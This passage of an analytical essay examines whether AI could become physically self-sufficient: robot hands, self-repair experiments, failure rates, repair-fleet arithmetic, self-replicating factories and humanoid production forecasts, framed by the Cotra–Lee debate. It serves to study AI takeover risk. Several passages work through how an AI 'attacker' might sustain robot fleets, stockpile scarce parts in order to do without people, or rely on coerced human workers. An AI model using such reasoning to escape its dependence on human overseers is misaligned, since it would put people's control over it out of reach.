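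Lee concedes that if robots were cheap and reliable, they could do most tasks even with "crappy hands", though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. This weakens the argument that poor hands limit robots, because AI could become self-sufficient, though slowly, without a breakthrough in touch. Such redesign would be less useful to an attacker in somebody else's building, where the machines would still have their original knobs.

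The answer also affects how much warning there would be. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a test service that lets customers run its latest models from the cloud on their own robots. Better software could therefore spread almost at once, while someone would have to manufacture better hands and fit them to the robots.

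## Can robots repair and reassemble themselves?

Even a robot with good software and hands will eventually break down. Suppose the motor in its elbow starts to fail. The robot might notice that the motor is running hot, or switch to its other arm. It, or another robot, might replace the motor. If its body consisted of simple modules, it might drop the faulty one and pick up another. People call all four self-repair, but they have progressed very unevenly. Noticing faults is routine in factories, while building a body out of modules works only in laboratories, usually with a person at the controls.

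### Robots that absorb other robots

The best-known experiment with modules comes from Columbia University. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024; published in Science Advances in July 2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues argue that robots should be able to grow and heal by taking in parts from their surroundings and from other robots. Under their two rules, a robot may get physical help only from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robot parts, with no new types of component.

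Each module, called a Truss Link, is a 280 g bar that can stretch from 28 to 43 cm. Columbia Engineering describes it as a robotic magnet stick inspired by the toy Geomag. A magnet at each end swivels freely, so bars can join at almost any angle. A bar detaches by pulling its magnets inside. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards.

In the main experiment, seven bars moved down a carpeted course 3.9 metres long:

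1. Three bars joined into a triangle and three others into a three-pointed star.
2. The triangle and the star joined into a flat diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
4. The pyramid picked up the seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

The stick made the pyramid 66.5 percent faster on a ten-degree downhill slope. Even with the stick, its speed was only about three millimetres a second, or 11 metres an hour, as calculated from the measurements.

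The robots depended heavily on people, who built the modules at a materials cost of more than $200 each and supplied the power in their batteries. An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements. The team also built the slopes, the ledge and the obstacle, and kept adjusting them over 37 attempts while the operator learned to fold the pyramid. The sixth try after the last adjustment succeeded.

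Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes with random movements to see how often the shapes would form without an operator. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 percent of them, helped by starting positions that copied the real experiment. The pyramid never appeared. The researchers argue that it would have appeared with enough runs, because it was possible on the real course, and that the bars could therefore "grow" even by moving at random. That may be true, but growing this way could take far too long to be useful.

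They also tested two kinds of repair. In one, a triangle, a star and a diamond each crawled off a 30 cm ledge and came apart on landing. All three recovered their shape at least once, although several attempts failed, some because bars rolled away. The fall broke only the magnetic connections, and the team kept the ledge low to avoid damaging the bars.

In the other test, the pyramid replaced a "dead" walking stick in about six minutes. The bars are programmed to let go when their batteries run low. The stick went through this shutdown, dropped off and rolled down the slope. The pyramid then toppled twice to get into position and picked up a new bar. But a bar needs its motors to let go, so one with a jammed motor might stay attached.

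Finally, a pyramid with a walking stick helped other bars form a second pyramid by lifting them through a slot in a platform. The team needed 61 trials to find an arrangement that worked, and then succeeded three times in ten. The failures came from operator mistakes, low batteries, lost Wi-Fi and similar problems. Larger bodies would be even harder to assemble because their weight grows faster than the strength of their magnetic joints.

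The Truss Links can move but sense almost nothing. *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) describes modules that can identify the shape they form together and detect whether it is damaged, but they can't move, so someone has to put the missing brick back. A system that could repair itself would need both abilities, and neither team has combined them yet.

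### Noticing a fault and working around it

Ordinary factory robots can already detect faults fairly well. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, describes a service from the robot maker FANUC whose software predicts when a part will fail, orders a replacement and sends a technician, who does the physical repair.

Detecting a fault doesn't help a robot much if all it can do is stop. People's Daily Online reports that at a 2026 robot climbing contest on Mount Tai in China, a Unitree G1 overheated partway up and its operator withdrew it for safety.

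Some robots can adjust to damage and keep working. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes a soft robotic wrist whose control software adapts to damage within seconds. The software handles damage and repair the same way, by learning how the wrist now responds. This is useful after a repair because patched flexible plastic rarely behaves as it did when new, but people still have to do the patching.

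A few materials can mend themselves. The robot skin in *VSL-Skin* (2026) contains small cells of metal that melts at a low temperature. If an overload cracks the metal, heating the cell once restores it completely. More serious damage has to be repaired by hand. After the researchers deliberately broke four cells, they cut out the damaged section and glued the skin back together.

In his debate with Cotra, Lee says that a cut finger heals and that he doesn't think anyone knows how to manufacture something similar. The skin is a partial exception, but although melting would close a crack in a gear, it wouldn't replace metal worn off the teeth by years of use.

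For a single strike, a machine may need no self-repair beyond adjusting to damage, but in a longer campaign faults would accumulate and somebody would have to replace parts.

### Replacing a part

Robots can already do some maintenance. *Maintenance automation* (2025) tested one on four jobs: fitting a peg into a hole, removing and refitting a panel held by screws, opening a screwed cover to change the lubricant, and replacing a valve. The robot had to do the disassembly and reassembly by itself. It moved to known positions where it could, used a camera to line things up, and controlled its movements by force when parts touched. A mechanic's work includes many more jobs than these, and much of it begins with finding out what is wrong.

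Equipment that was not designed for robots is harder for them to repair. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (2026) describes a two-armed robot for taking apart and repairing the electronics that control industrial machines, work that people regularly do by hand. The software plans the work using a map of the device's parts, and the robot checks its progress with sensors. A person can also operate it by remote control. The paper mainly covers disassembly, which is only the first part of a repair.

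There seems to be no public test from 2026 in which one humanoid repairs another, but a Japanese company has started sending people to repair broken humanoids. *Japanese company develops a humanoid robot 'ambulance' for on-the-spot repairs* (James, 2026) describes a van that carries spare parts and a spare robot. Engineers go on every call, according to *Japan to launch first ambulance for humanoids* (Qazinform, 2026). If they can't fix the robot on the spot, they leave the spare and take the broken one to a workshop.

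Redesigning robots to be easier to repair might be quicker than teaching them to do difficult repairs. A humanoid can change its own battery because its designers made the battery easy to remove. If a whole arm came off as easily, another robot might be able to replace it without knowing which part inside had failed. That would make repairs simpler, but the spares would cost more.

### How often do robots break down?

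Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which is the total working time of a group of machines divided by the number of failures. The figure can be much longer than any machine has run. If 1,000 robot arms each work for 100 hours and one of them fails, the mean time between failures is 100,000 hours, although the test hasn't shown that any arm can last longer than 100 hours.

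Makers of industrial arms claim their products run for 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, according to Sickler, whose company sells software for monitoring robots. He contrasts this with data from more than 400 factories on robot cells, each a robot and the conveyors, sensors and tools around it. The cells stop every 87 minutes on average and are out of action 12 percent of the time. The robot itself causes only about a fifth of the problems, and people fix three-quarters of the others within 12 minutes.

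Sickler adds that a quarter of the robot problems are physical breakages, such as worn gears and bearings. Some of his percentages probably refer to lost time rather than the number of stops. If they all referred to stops, robots would break every 29 hours, which can't be right for machines that supposedly last 40,000 hours. Either way, a factory robot depends on people who deal with many small problems around it.

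Evidence about humanoids is much thinner. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* says that its robots had "minimal hardware failures" in more than 1,250 hours of work but doesn't say how many. The forearm failed most often because it packs a lot of movement into a small space that easily gets hot. Figure has since removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. The company wanted the robots to place more than 99 percent of loads correctly and to need no human interventions, but according to Assembly Magazine, Figure published no data on how well they met those goals.

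According to Lebanon24, the Chinese company AgiBot says a group of its robots worked for more than 64 hours over six days in a factory in Nanchang, completing over 60,000 tasks with a 99.99 percent success rate. That would be an impressive result, with only about six failed tasks, but the run was too short to show much about durability. If breakdowns are equally likely at any time, a robot that breaks down every 140 working hours on average has a 63 percent chance of working for 64 hours without one.

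Beijing's city government set durability targets for humanoid robots in a November 2026 plan, which Cheng (2026) explains in a Beijing News commentary. The plan calls for humanoids that average more than 2,000 hours between failures by 2028 and have a design life of over five years, with fewer than 10 percent of their main moving parts failing in a year. More than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 were for shows, research and data collection, so relatively few have gone to factories and warehouses, where long shifts would test their durability.

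| Machine | Mean time between failures | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | 40,000–100,000 hours | Makers' claims |
| Industrial arm with its surrounding equipment | 87 minutes | Factory data |
| Humanoid in 2028 | More than 2,000 hours | Beijing's target |
| Lee's hypothetical robot | About a week | Illustration |

Delivery robots would make a good comparison, since they have worked outdoors for years. But Lee gives no breakdown rate for Starship's robots, so his example doesn't show how much the need for repairs has limited their use.

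### Ten thousand robots that fail every week

Suppose a fleet of 10,000 robots works 20 hours a day, and each robot breaks down once a week on average, as in Lee's example. That makes about 1,430 failures a day. If another robot needs four hours for each repair, the fleet needs about 5,700 hours of repair work a day, which 286 robots could do. Four hours is not a lot of time for a slow robot, but Sickler puts even the long repairs in factory robot cells at between one and almost three hours.

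The repair robots will break down as well. The 286 need about eight more to maintain them, and those eight need a fraction of another, for a total of about 294. Each added group is much smaller than the last if a repair takes much less time than a robot works between failures, which avoids the endless chain of robots servicing other robots that worried a writer in Electronic Design.

The number of repair robots depends on this ratio:

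$$\text{repair robots} = \text{fleet size} \times \frac{\text{hours per repair}}{\text{working hours between failures}}$$

The estimates vary widely with the assumptions, but most are manageable. The table leaves out the few extra robots needed to repair the repair robots.

| Working hours between failures | Hours per repair | Repair robots for a fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 (a week) | 4 | 286 |
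| 140 | 12 | 857 |
| 140 | 40 | 2,857 |
| 20 (a day) | 4 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 (Beijing's target) | 4 | 20 |

So labour is probably not the main obstacle. The calculation has a much weaker assumption, which is that the repair robots can fix everything. If some failures are beyond them, the fleet loses those robots for good. This is how many of the 10,000 would be left after 90 days:

| Share of failures that robots can't fix | Left if robots fail weekly | Left if they fail every 2,000 working hours |
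|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,800 | 9,900 |
| 5% | 5,300 | 9,600 |
| 20% | 760 | 8,400 |
| All | Almost none | 4,100 |

If each robot fails weekly and repair robots can fix 95 percent of problems, almost half the fleet is still lost within three months. Adding more repair robots wouldn't help, because they would all lack the same skills. Making the robots more reliable would help a lot. If they met Beijing's reliability target, about 4,000 of them would still be working after three months without repairs. A campaign lasting a few weeks might then not need self-repair, because an attacker could bring extra robots instead.

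Spare parts are the other weak point. If half of the weekly failures are in the forearm, the fleet needs about 714 replacement forearms a day, and a warehouse of 20,000 would be empty in four weeks. After that, the repair robots could take good forearms from broken robots. Each broken robot has one good forearm left, so two broken robots make one working robot, and the fleet would halve about every 19 days. Taking parts from other machines, as the Truss Links do, slows the decline, but the fleet will keep shrinking unless somebody manufactures new parts.

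These problems are much easier for an attacker with human helpers. The fleet of 1,000 robots holding a port needed about 143 repairs a day. At four hours per repair, about 70 mechanics could keep up, and they could also deal with unfamiliar faults and improvise when they run out of the right part.

### Keeping the computers and the power on

An AI also depends on the computers it runs on and the power stations that supply them. Data centres already handle the first two kinds of self-repair fairly well. Monitoring software can detect that a server has failed and move its work to another. But people still have to replace power supplies, storage drives and cables, clean or change filters, fix leaks in the cooling system and service the backup generators.

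If all of these people disappeared, a failure in the cooling or power supply would probably be a more urgent problem than failing chips, because it could stop all the chips in a data centre at once. If 5 percent of the chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after 13 years.

Engineers protect against such failures by installing spares, but the spares need repairs too. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps and can run on either one, and each pump fails every five years on average. If nobody repairs them, both will have failed after an average of 7.5 years. If someone repairs a broken pump within about a week, the average time until both are broken at once is

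$$\frac{3\lambda + \mu}{2\lambda^2} \approx 660 \text{ years}$$

Here λ is the number of failures per pump per year (0.2) and μ is the number of repairs one person or robot could complete in a year (52). The real figure would be much lower, since a flood or a bad batch of parts could disable both pumps at once. But the example shows how much the reliability of infrastructure depends on routine repairs. A robot that could only replace this one kind of pump would make the cooling system far more reliable, though it couldn't repair a burnt-out transformer.

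Power stations need a wider range of maintenance. Some of it resembles tasks robots have already done in tests, such as changing valves and lubricants or opening up control electronics. People also weld leaking pipes, lift heavy turbine parts, replace transformers and clear fallen trees from power lines. A solar farm has far fewer moving parts than a coal plant, but its electronics still fail and storms can damage its panels.

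*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself without people, including self-diagnosis, self-repair and the supply of spare parts as separate items. It suggests that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology. That estimate deserves little weight because it is based on difficulty ratings from chatbots.

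Lee's argument is more convincing. He accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could get by with ones that broke down every week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. But he thinks it would need far more, because the work is spread across the world. Someone has to climb telephone poles, connect cables in crawl spaces and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there needs attention. Even if robots do 99 percent of a job, a person may have to be there for the remaining 1 percent.

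Those people might not need much expertise. Cotra suggests that an AI could guide unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks people wouldn't put up with this, but that it would become possible at least a decade before robots could do everything themselves at a reasonable cost.

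## Can machines build more machines without people?

Robots have helped to build robots for more than forty years. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a factory where industrial robots would make other robots almost without human intervention (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). The factory would open with 100 supervisors. Within five years the company expected to employ 200 people there, fewer than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary factory would need for the same output.

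A factory like that still buys its steel, electronics and electricity from companies staffed by people. Without those people, the machines would have to do their jobs and the jobs of everyone who supplies those companies.

### A machine in a sea of spare parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself. His simplest version has an arm and a memory tape, and lives in a "sea" of spare parts:

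1. The tape specifies the next part. The machine picks parts out of the sea and throws them back until it finds the right one.
2. It joins this part to the ones it has already assembled, and repeats the search until the new body is complete.
3. It copies its own tape onto the blank tape of the new machine.
4. It switches the new machine on.

Von Neumann's machine can copy itself because it uses the tape that describes its body in two ways. It follows the tape as instructions for building a new body, then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, as a photocopier duplicates a page. Living cells use DNA in much the same way. This answers an old argument that self-copying is impossible because a machine's description of itself is part of the machine, and so would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. The tape doesn't need to describe itself because the machine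 copies it directly.

He described this machine only informally, but he also proved mathematically that self-reproduction is possible in a simplified world made of squares on a grid, so there is no logical barrier to it. The weak point is that the machine doesn't have to make the sea of parts it builds from. In the extreme case, a robot could "reproduce" by pushing a fuse into a robot that someone else had almost finished. The magnetic bars from Columbia University are closer to that robot than to a living cell, because people made all their motors and batteries.

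### NASA's factory on the Moon

A real factory would have to make the parts. A self-reproducing factory's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. With 100 percent closure, it needs only raw materials and energy from its surroundings. Otherwise, it needs deliveries of whatever it can't make for as long as it keeps growing.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes a lunar factory designed to copy itself. A 100-ton "seed" would land and spend a year unpacking itself. Its robots would then dig up lunar soil, extract metals and other elements, make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. Each year the factory would produce another 100 tons of its own machinery. Nobody built any of it, and the team chose one year as a trial value for the copying time, so the study is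 not evidence of how fast a factory could copy itself.

The report says output could reach about a million tons a year after ten years. This assumes that every existing factory can help build the next one, however many there are. By the end, more than 12,000 factories would together be finishing a new one every 43 minutes. If each factory instead made one copy of itself a year, output after ten years would be 51,200 tons a year, about a twenty-fourth as much.

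A factory needs three kinds of closure to build a copy of itself. It has to process matter in every way its own construction requires, generate enough power in the right form, and control the whole operation. Better AI would help mostly with control, because even an AI that knew everything about ball bearings would need a machine to grind them.

The study's closure estimate of 90 to 96 percent is weaker than it looks, because it comes from earlier studies of space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. The team itself calculated only how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get the chemical elements in one kilogram of its own machinery. Between 2 and 14 kg of soil would supply over 90 percent of them by mass. Getting all of them would take 45 kg if the designers used only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 kg if they used the 84 elements found in American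 industry. The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95 percent and ship the rest from Earth as "vitamins". Freitas and Zachary give microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely examples.

The right elements are also much easier to get than the right parts. Beach sand is full of silicon, but turning it into a computer chip takes some of the most complicated machinery in the world. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper, points out that a fully closed factory must also make every tool it uses to make its parts.

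Those tools have parts of their own, which may need further tools. Freitas and Gilbreath show when this process comes to an end. Suppose a factory starts with N kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average r new kinds. The total is

$$N(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{N}{1-r}$$

if r is less than 1. A factory with 1,000 kinds of part would end up with 2,000 if r is 0.5, with 10,000 if r is 0.9, and with 100,000 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends.

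People and their machines make all the world's machines, so the chain of machines needed to make other machines can end. But the world economy is enormous, and Freitas and Gilbreath say that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. The minimum size matters more than whether machines can reproduce in principle. An AI might manage to build such an economy fairly early if it needs only a few hundred factories, but it would take far longer if it needs most of the industry on Earth.

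### The last few percent

Suppose a machine economy reaches 96 percent closure by mass and builds a million robots of 60 kg each. The robots weigh 60,000 tonnes in total, so 2,400 tonnes of parts, or 2.4 kg per robot, still have to come from outside. Those parts are likely to be the hardest to make, such as chips, sensors and precision bearings.

Closure by mass can make a factory look more independent than it is. If it rose to 99.9 percent, each 60 kg robot would need only 60 g of outside parts. But if those parts were the chips, the robot wouldn't work without them, and the factory would depend on chip plants as much as before.

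The parts are easy to store because they have so little mass. About a hundred shipping containers could hold 2,400 tonnes, so an AI that planned to do without people might stockpile the parts first. A stockpile would work quite well for maintaining a fixed number of robots, but much less well for increasing that number. If a million robots doubled their number every year and had parts for ten million more, they would run out after about three and a half years. Doubling the stockpile would add less than one year.

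### How many robots do factories make now?

Denain and Rivière estimated robot production for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give these figures:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
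| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

They warn against relying on the trend for humanoids. Doubling output is much easier from a few hundred robots than from 500,000, and most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots couldn't do much useful work. That demand may be a poor guide to how many a factory or a mine would buy. If the trend continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. The number of robot arms, which do much of the real work in factories, is growing far more slowly.

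Growth has stayed fast in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint: Global humanoid robot shipments pass 16,000 in Q3* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Compared with Epoch's estimate for 2025, that would be a doubling about every seven months, though Epoch and Counterpoint may count differently.

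The definition matters a lot, because counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two:

- Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted 19,100 worldwide, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).
- Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).
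- A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).
- The head of a Chinese industry body put the Chinese total above 40,000, as Liao (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

Some of the gap may come from wheeled robots with a human-like upper body. Unitree leaves these out of its total of about 18,000 humanoids made by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). The counts for 2025 also differ, though by less. The consultancy Omdia put worldwide shipments at about 13,000, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives 14,400 for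 Chinese producers alone, which implies about 18,000 worldwide.

Very few of these robots seem to be making anything, and only factory robots would bring machines closer to reproducing themselves. Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70 percent of shipments as industrial or commercial, but that presumably includes robots that greet visitors. ITHome quotes Counterpoint as saying that theme parks, shops and reception desks drove the recent growth, while factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids were useful.

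### What would limit faster production?

Denain and Rivière asked how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Money would then hardly limit growth, but manufacturers would still need factories and parts.

A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and more often 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although converting an existing American car plant can take as little as 6 to 10 months. To make ten million humanoid robots a year, companies would need about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas plant. Building these factories would take around 40,000 workers, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000, not counting workers at suppliers.

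Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. Building a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the cameras the world makes. The tightest limit is the precision reducer, the gearbox between motor and joint that trades speed for force. Planetary reducers suit heavily loaded joints such as the thighs. Manufacturers make about 3 million of them a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot. They also make 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for the same number of humanoids at four per robot.

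This ceiling could be too high, because it assumes that every suitable gearbox in the world goes into a humanoid, and more complex hands could triple the number each robot needs. But current output is only about a tenth of the ceiling, and the ceiling can rise, partly because these gearboxes need accuracy only to within micrometres, whereas chips need nanometre accuracy and clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox production to quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times with one.

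They also looked at past emergencies. When the United States entered the Second World War, yearly growth in its fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Across the cases they consider most comparable, growth multipliers rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That range excludes the highest and lowest factors in their table, which were over 4 for American synthetic rubber and about 1.2 for small first-person-view drones during the war in Ukraine.

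Their forecasts suppose that a huge surge in demand begins at the end of 2027. These are the yearly rates of production they think the world could reach three years later:

| Type | Achievable by the end of 2030 | Ambitious but plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Reaching more than 15 million humanoids a year would require unusually favorable conditions. Smart Analytics Global, which doesn't assume such a surge, expects half a million in 2030, WAM reports.

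Drone production can increase fastest. Ukraine began making small attack drones in workshops, not factories, and output passed two million a year. A campaign that lost 1,000 drones a day would need 365,000 a year, or about 2 percent of the drones made in 2025, though many of the drones made that year would be unsuitable. Production capacity is therefore a weak obstacle for a state at war.

All these forecasts assume that "ordinary human engineers, managers, and factory workers are running things". Denain and Rivière deliberately left out robots that build robots. The forecasts therefore estimate how fast people could supply an AI with robots, but give almost no evidence about what those robots could make once the people were gone.

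### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, covers the case that Epoch left out. Forethought calls the paper a rough note and says it isn't very confident in the methods. The note describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, and divides it into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making each worker twice as productive, running organisations three times as well, and doubling the number of manual workers as office jobs disappear. These gains probably overlap, since well-run firms are productive partly because they have good workers. Ten times the output would also require far more steel and machinery, which take time to make.

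In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A whole set of factories, rather than a single robot, would copy itself. The factories would make parts for each other's machines until together they could make everything in the set. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones.

Forethought estimates that robots in the second stage could at first double their number in about a year. It gets there by two routes.

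One Forethought estimate compares the value factories add in a year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "billion" instead of "trillion", evidently by mistake). If all that added value were new machinery, the factories would need about two years to produce as much capital as they contained. Forethought shortens this to a year or less because AI might make the factories two to four times as productive.

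The other estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive per hour might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive and building quickly costs more, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the human planners and engineers.

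The same note also says that doubling would probably take "a few years" in the real world, so one year is best read as the fast end of its range.

If a tenth of the machinery wore out each year, factories that produced 48 percent of their own value annually would still double in about two years, because new machines would also start producing. The assumption about closure matters much more than wear. American factories make food, medicine and washing powder as well as machines, and a brewery can't switch to making lathes. The robot that pays for itself in five months does so by earning money, which somebody spends on gearboxes and chips from companies that employ people. Forethought has calculated how long a robot takes to pay for a copy in today's economy, not how long robots would take to make one by themselves. That could take much longer if even one necessary part were hard to produce.

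Later doublings might be faster. Based on how costs fell in other industries, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. It thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, since rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. These animals show that such speeds are physically possible, but their food already contains almost everything they need. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

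### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her January 2026 post she says it might exist within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Part of the disagreement is about when to start extrapolating from growth in robot production. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate from yearly doublings once everyone agreed that robots had good enough bodies. Cotra and Lee agree that costs and output become fairly predictable at that point, but Lee doesn't think robots have reached it, because today's are neither capable nor durable enough. He expects that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots will take 10 to 20 years.

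Lee's forecast implies growth at about the rate Forethought gives for solar panels, smartphones and electric cars. Companies have probably made fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far, so reaching 100 million would take about ten more doublings, and his 10 to 20 years allows one or two years for each. If the robots of 2026 counted as the working prototype, his reasoning would put 100 million of them between 2036 and 2046, which overlaps with Cotra's forecast. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether better software can turn today's humanoids into that prototype, and about the work that robots would have to learn.

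### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have never put into words.

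Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable. Cotra also argues that very capable AI could work out whatever it didn't know by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from its mistakes.

The first reply works well for faults that happen every week, since an AI that had worked alongside the engineers would have seen them many times. It works less well for a fault that happens once in ten years, or at a small supplier that nobody automated, so those cases depend on the second reply. Trial and error in a chip factory is slow however clever the AI is, because a wafer spends months passing through hundreds of steps, and a mistake near the beginning may show up only at the end.

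If only a few percent of chips fail each year, an AI population could survive a long time without new ones, as long as it kept the electricity and cooling running. Lee's argument is therefore a better reason to expect slow growth than collapse. But it becomes much more serious if the lost knowledge concerns power stations, because the machines might have only days to work it out.

### Who would pay to replace the last worker?

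Collier, the moderator, suggested that chip factories have strong reasons to automate, unlike delivery, where margins are thin. Lee wasn't sure. He suspected that chip makers have already automated most routine work and keep the remaining staff to fix machines when something goes wrong. Replacing them would save their salaries but might not produce more chips. Cotra answered that the financial incentive is to build more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, can't keep up with the demand she expects from AI companies, and a shortage of trained people makes it harder to expand, especially in America.

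This gives companies a good reason to automate most of the work, but a much weaker reason to automate the rest. A factory that replaces 1,980 of its 2,000 workers has saved 99 percent of the wages. Replacing the last 20 saves very little, and their jobs may be the hardest to automate. Lee expects specialised machines to produce this pattern nearly everywhere. Collier raised the related problem that many suppliers further up the chain have less to gain from automation than a chip factory does.

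Cotra answers that one kind of general-purpose robot could learn all 20 of the awkward jobs, so nobody would have to design a machine for each. Language models similarly learned to write code, essays and history answers from a single broad course of training. If she is right, the last workers could be replaced almost as quickly as the others. If general-purpose robots stay unreliable, companies seeking profit would probably stop automating just short of self-sufficiency and stay there for a long time, unless an AI pursued the last step for reasons of its own.

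In her January post, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. She argues that AI companies are keen to automate and could buy or replace slow suppliers. Epoch's figures suggest that a couple of years is little time to build enough robots. In its ambitious scenario, the world makes only 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after demand takes off, even with unlimited money. Cotra's estimate would hold only if companies had already installed many robots while the software was still improving, as she expects.

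### Jobs spread across the world

Lee's argument about remote mines and telephone poles may include some jobs that an AI population wouldn't need. Machines have no use for farms, schools, hospitals or broadband in people's homes. But Collier doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the industries that support AI from the rest. A chip plant needs ultra-pure chemicals, the chemical plant needs valves, and the valve maker needs steel and rubber seals.

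Suppose, for illustration, that the machine economy has 100,000 sites, including mines, power stations, ports and factories, and that each needs 50 general-purpose robots on hand. Those 5 million robots would take ten years to make at the present reducer ceiling, but a year or less at Epoch's ambitious rate for 2030. If the robots can do everything, dispersal only makes them more expensive, but if they can do 99 percent of the work and one person has to be at each site for the rest, the AI still needs 100,000 people. Lee's objection is therefore much stronger against robots that are nearly good enough than against fully capable ones.

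### Routes without robots

AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoids. Cotra imagines very advanced AI directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines, which could reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This would skip Forethought's second stage and reach something like its third.

A bacterium is a very small self-reproducing system with complete closure, since the cell makes all its own parts from simple chemicals. That doesn't prove anyone could design such a system to generate power, run computations or build what an AI needs. Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near making a machine that has a bird's efficiency and can land on a branch. He accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way eventually, but thinks it could take decades.

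This route would need neither gearboxes nor car plants, so production figures are irrelevant to it. The estimate depends almost entirely on how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could invent new technology, which Cotra and Lee also disagree about. Someone who finds the robot route implausible could still estimate a fairly early date based on this one, but would have very little evidence to check that estimate against.

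### How many people does AI need?

Lee agrees with Cotra's guess that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. He gives a similar figure for a hypothetical society in which AI makes the decisions and people do the physical work, but says he doesn't know whether the number is in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Nobody has counted, and Cotra would like a detailed map of the whole chain, showing what people and machines do at each stage, how automated TSMC and the power industry are, and how many people could disappear without affecting the AI.

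She cares about how many people an AI would need, even when the number is far above zero. An AI that needs a million people needs something like a functioning country, but if it needs only a few hundred, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. The number would have to halve every eight months to fall from 30 million to 1,000 in ten years.

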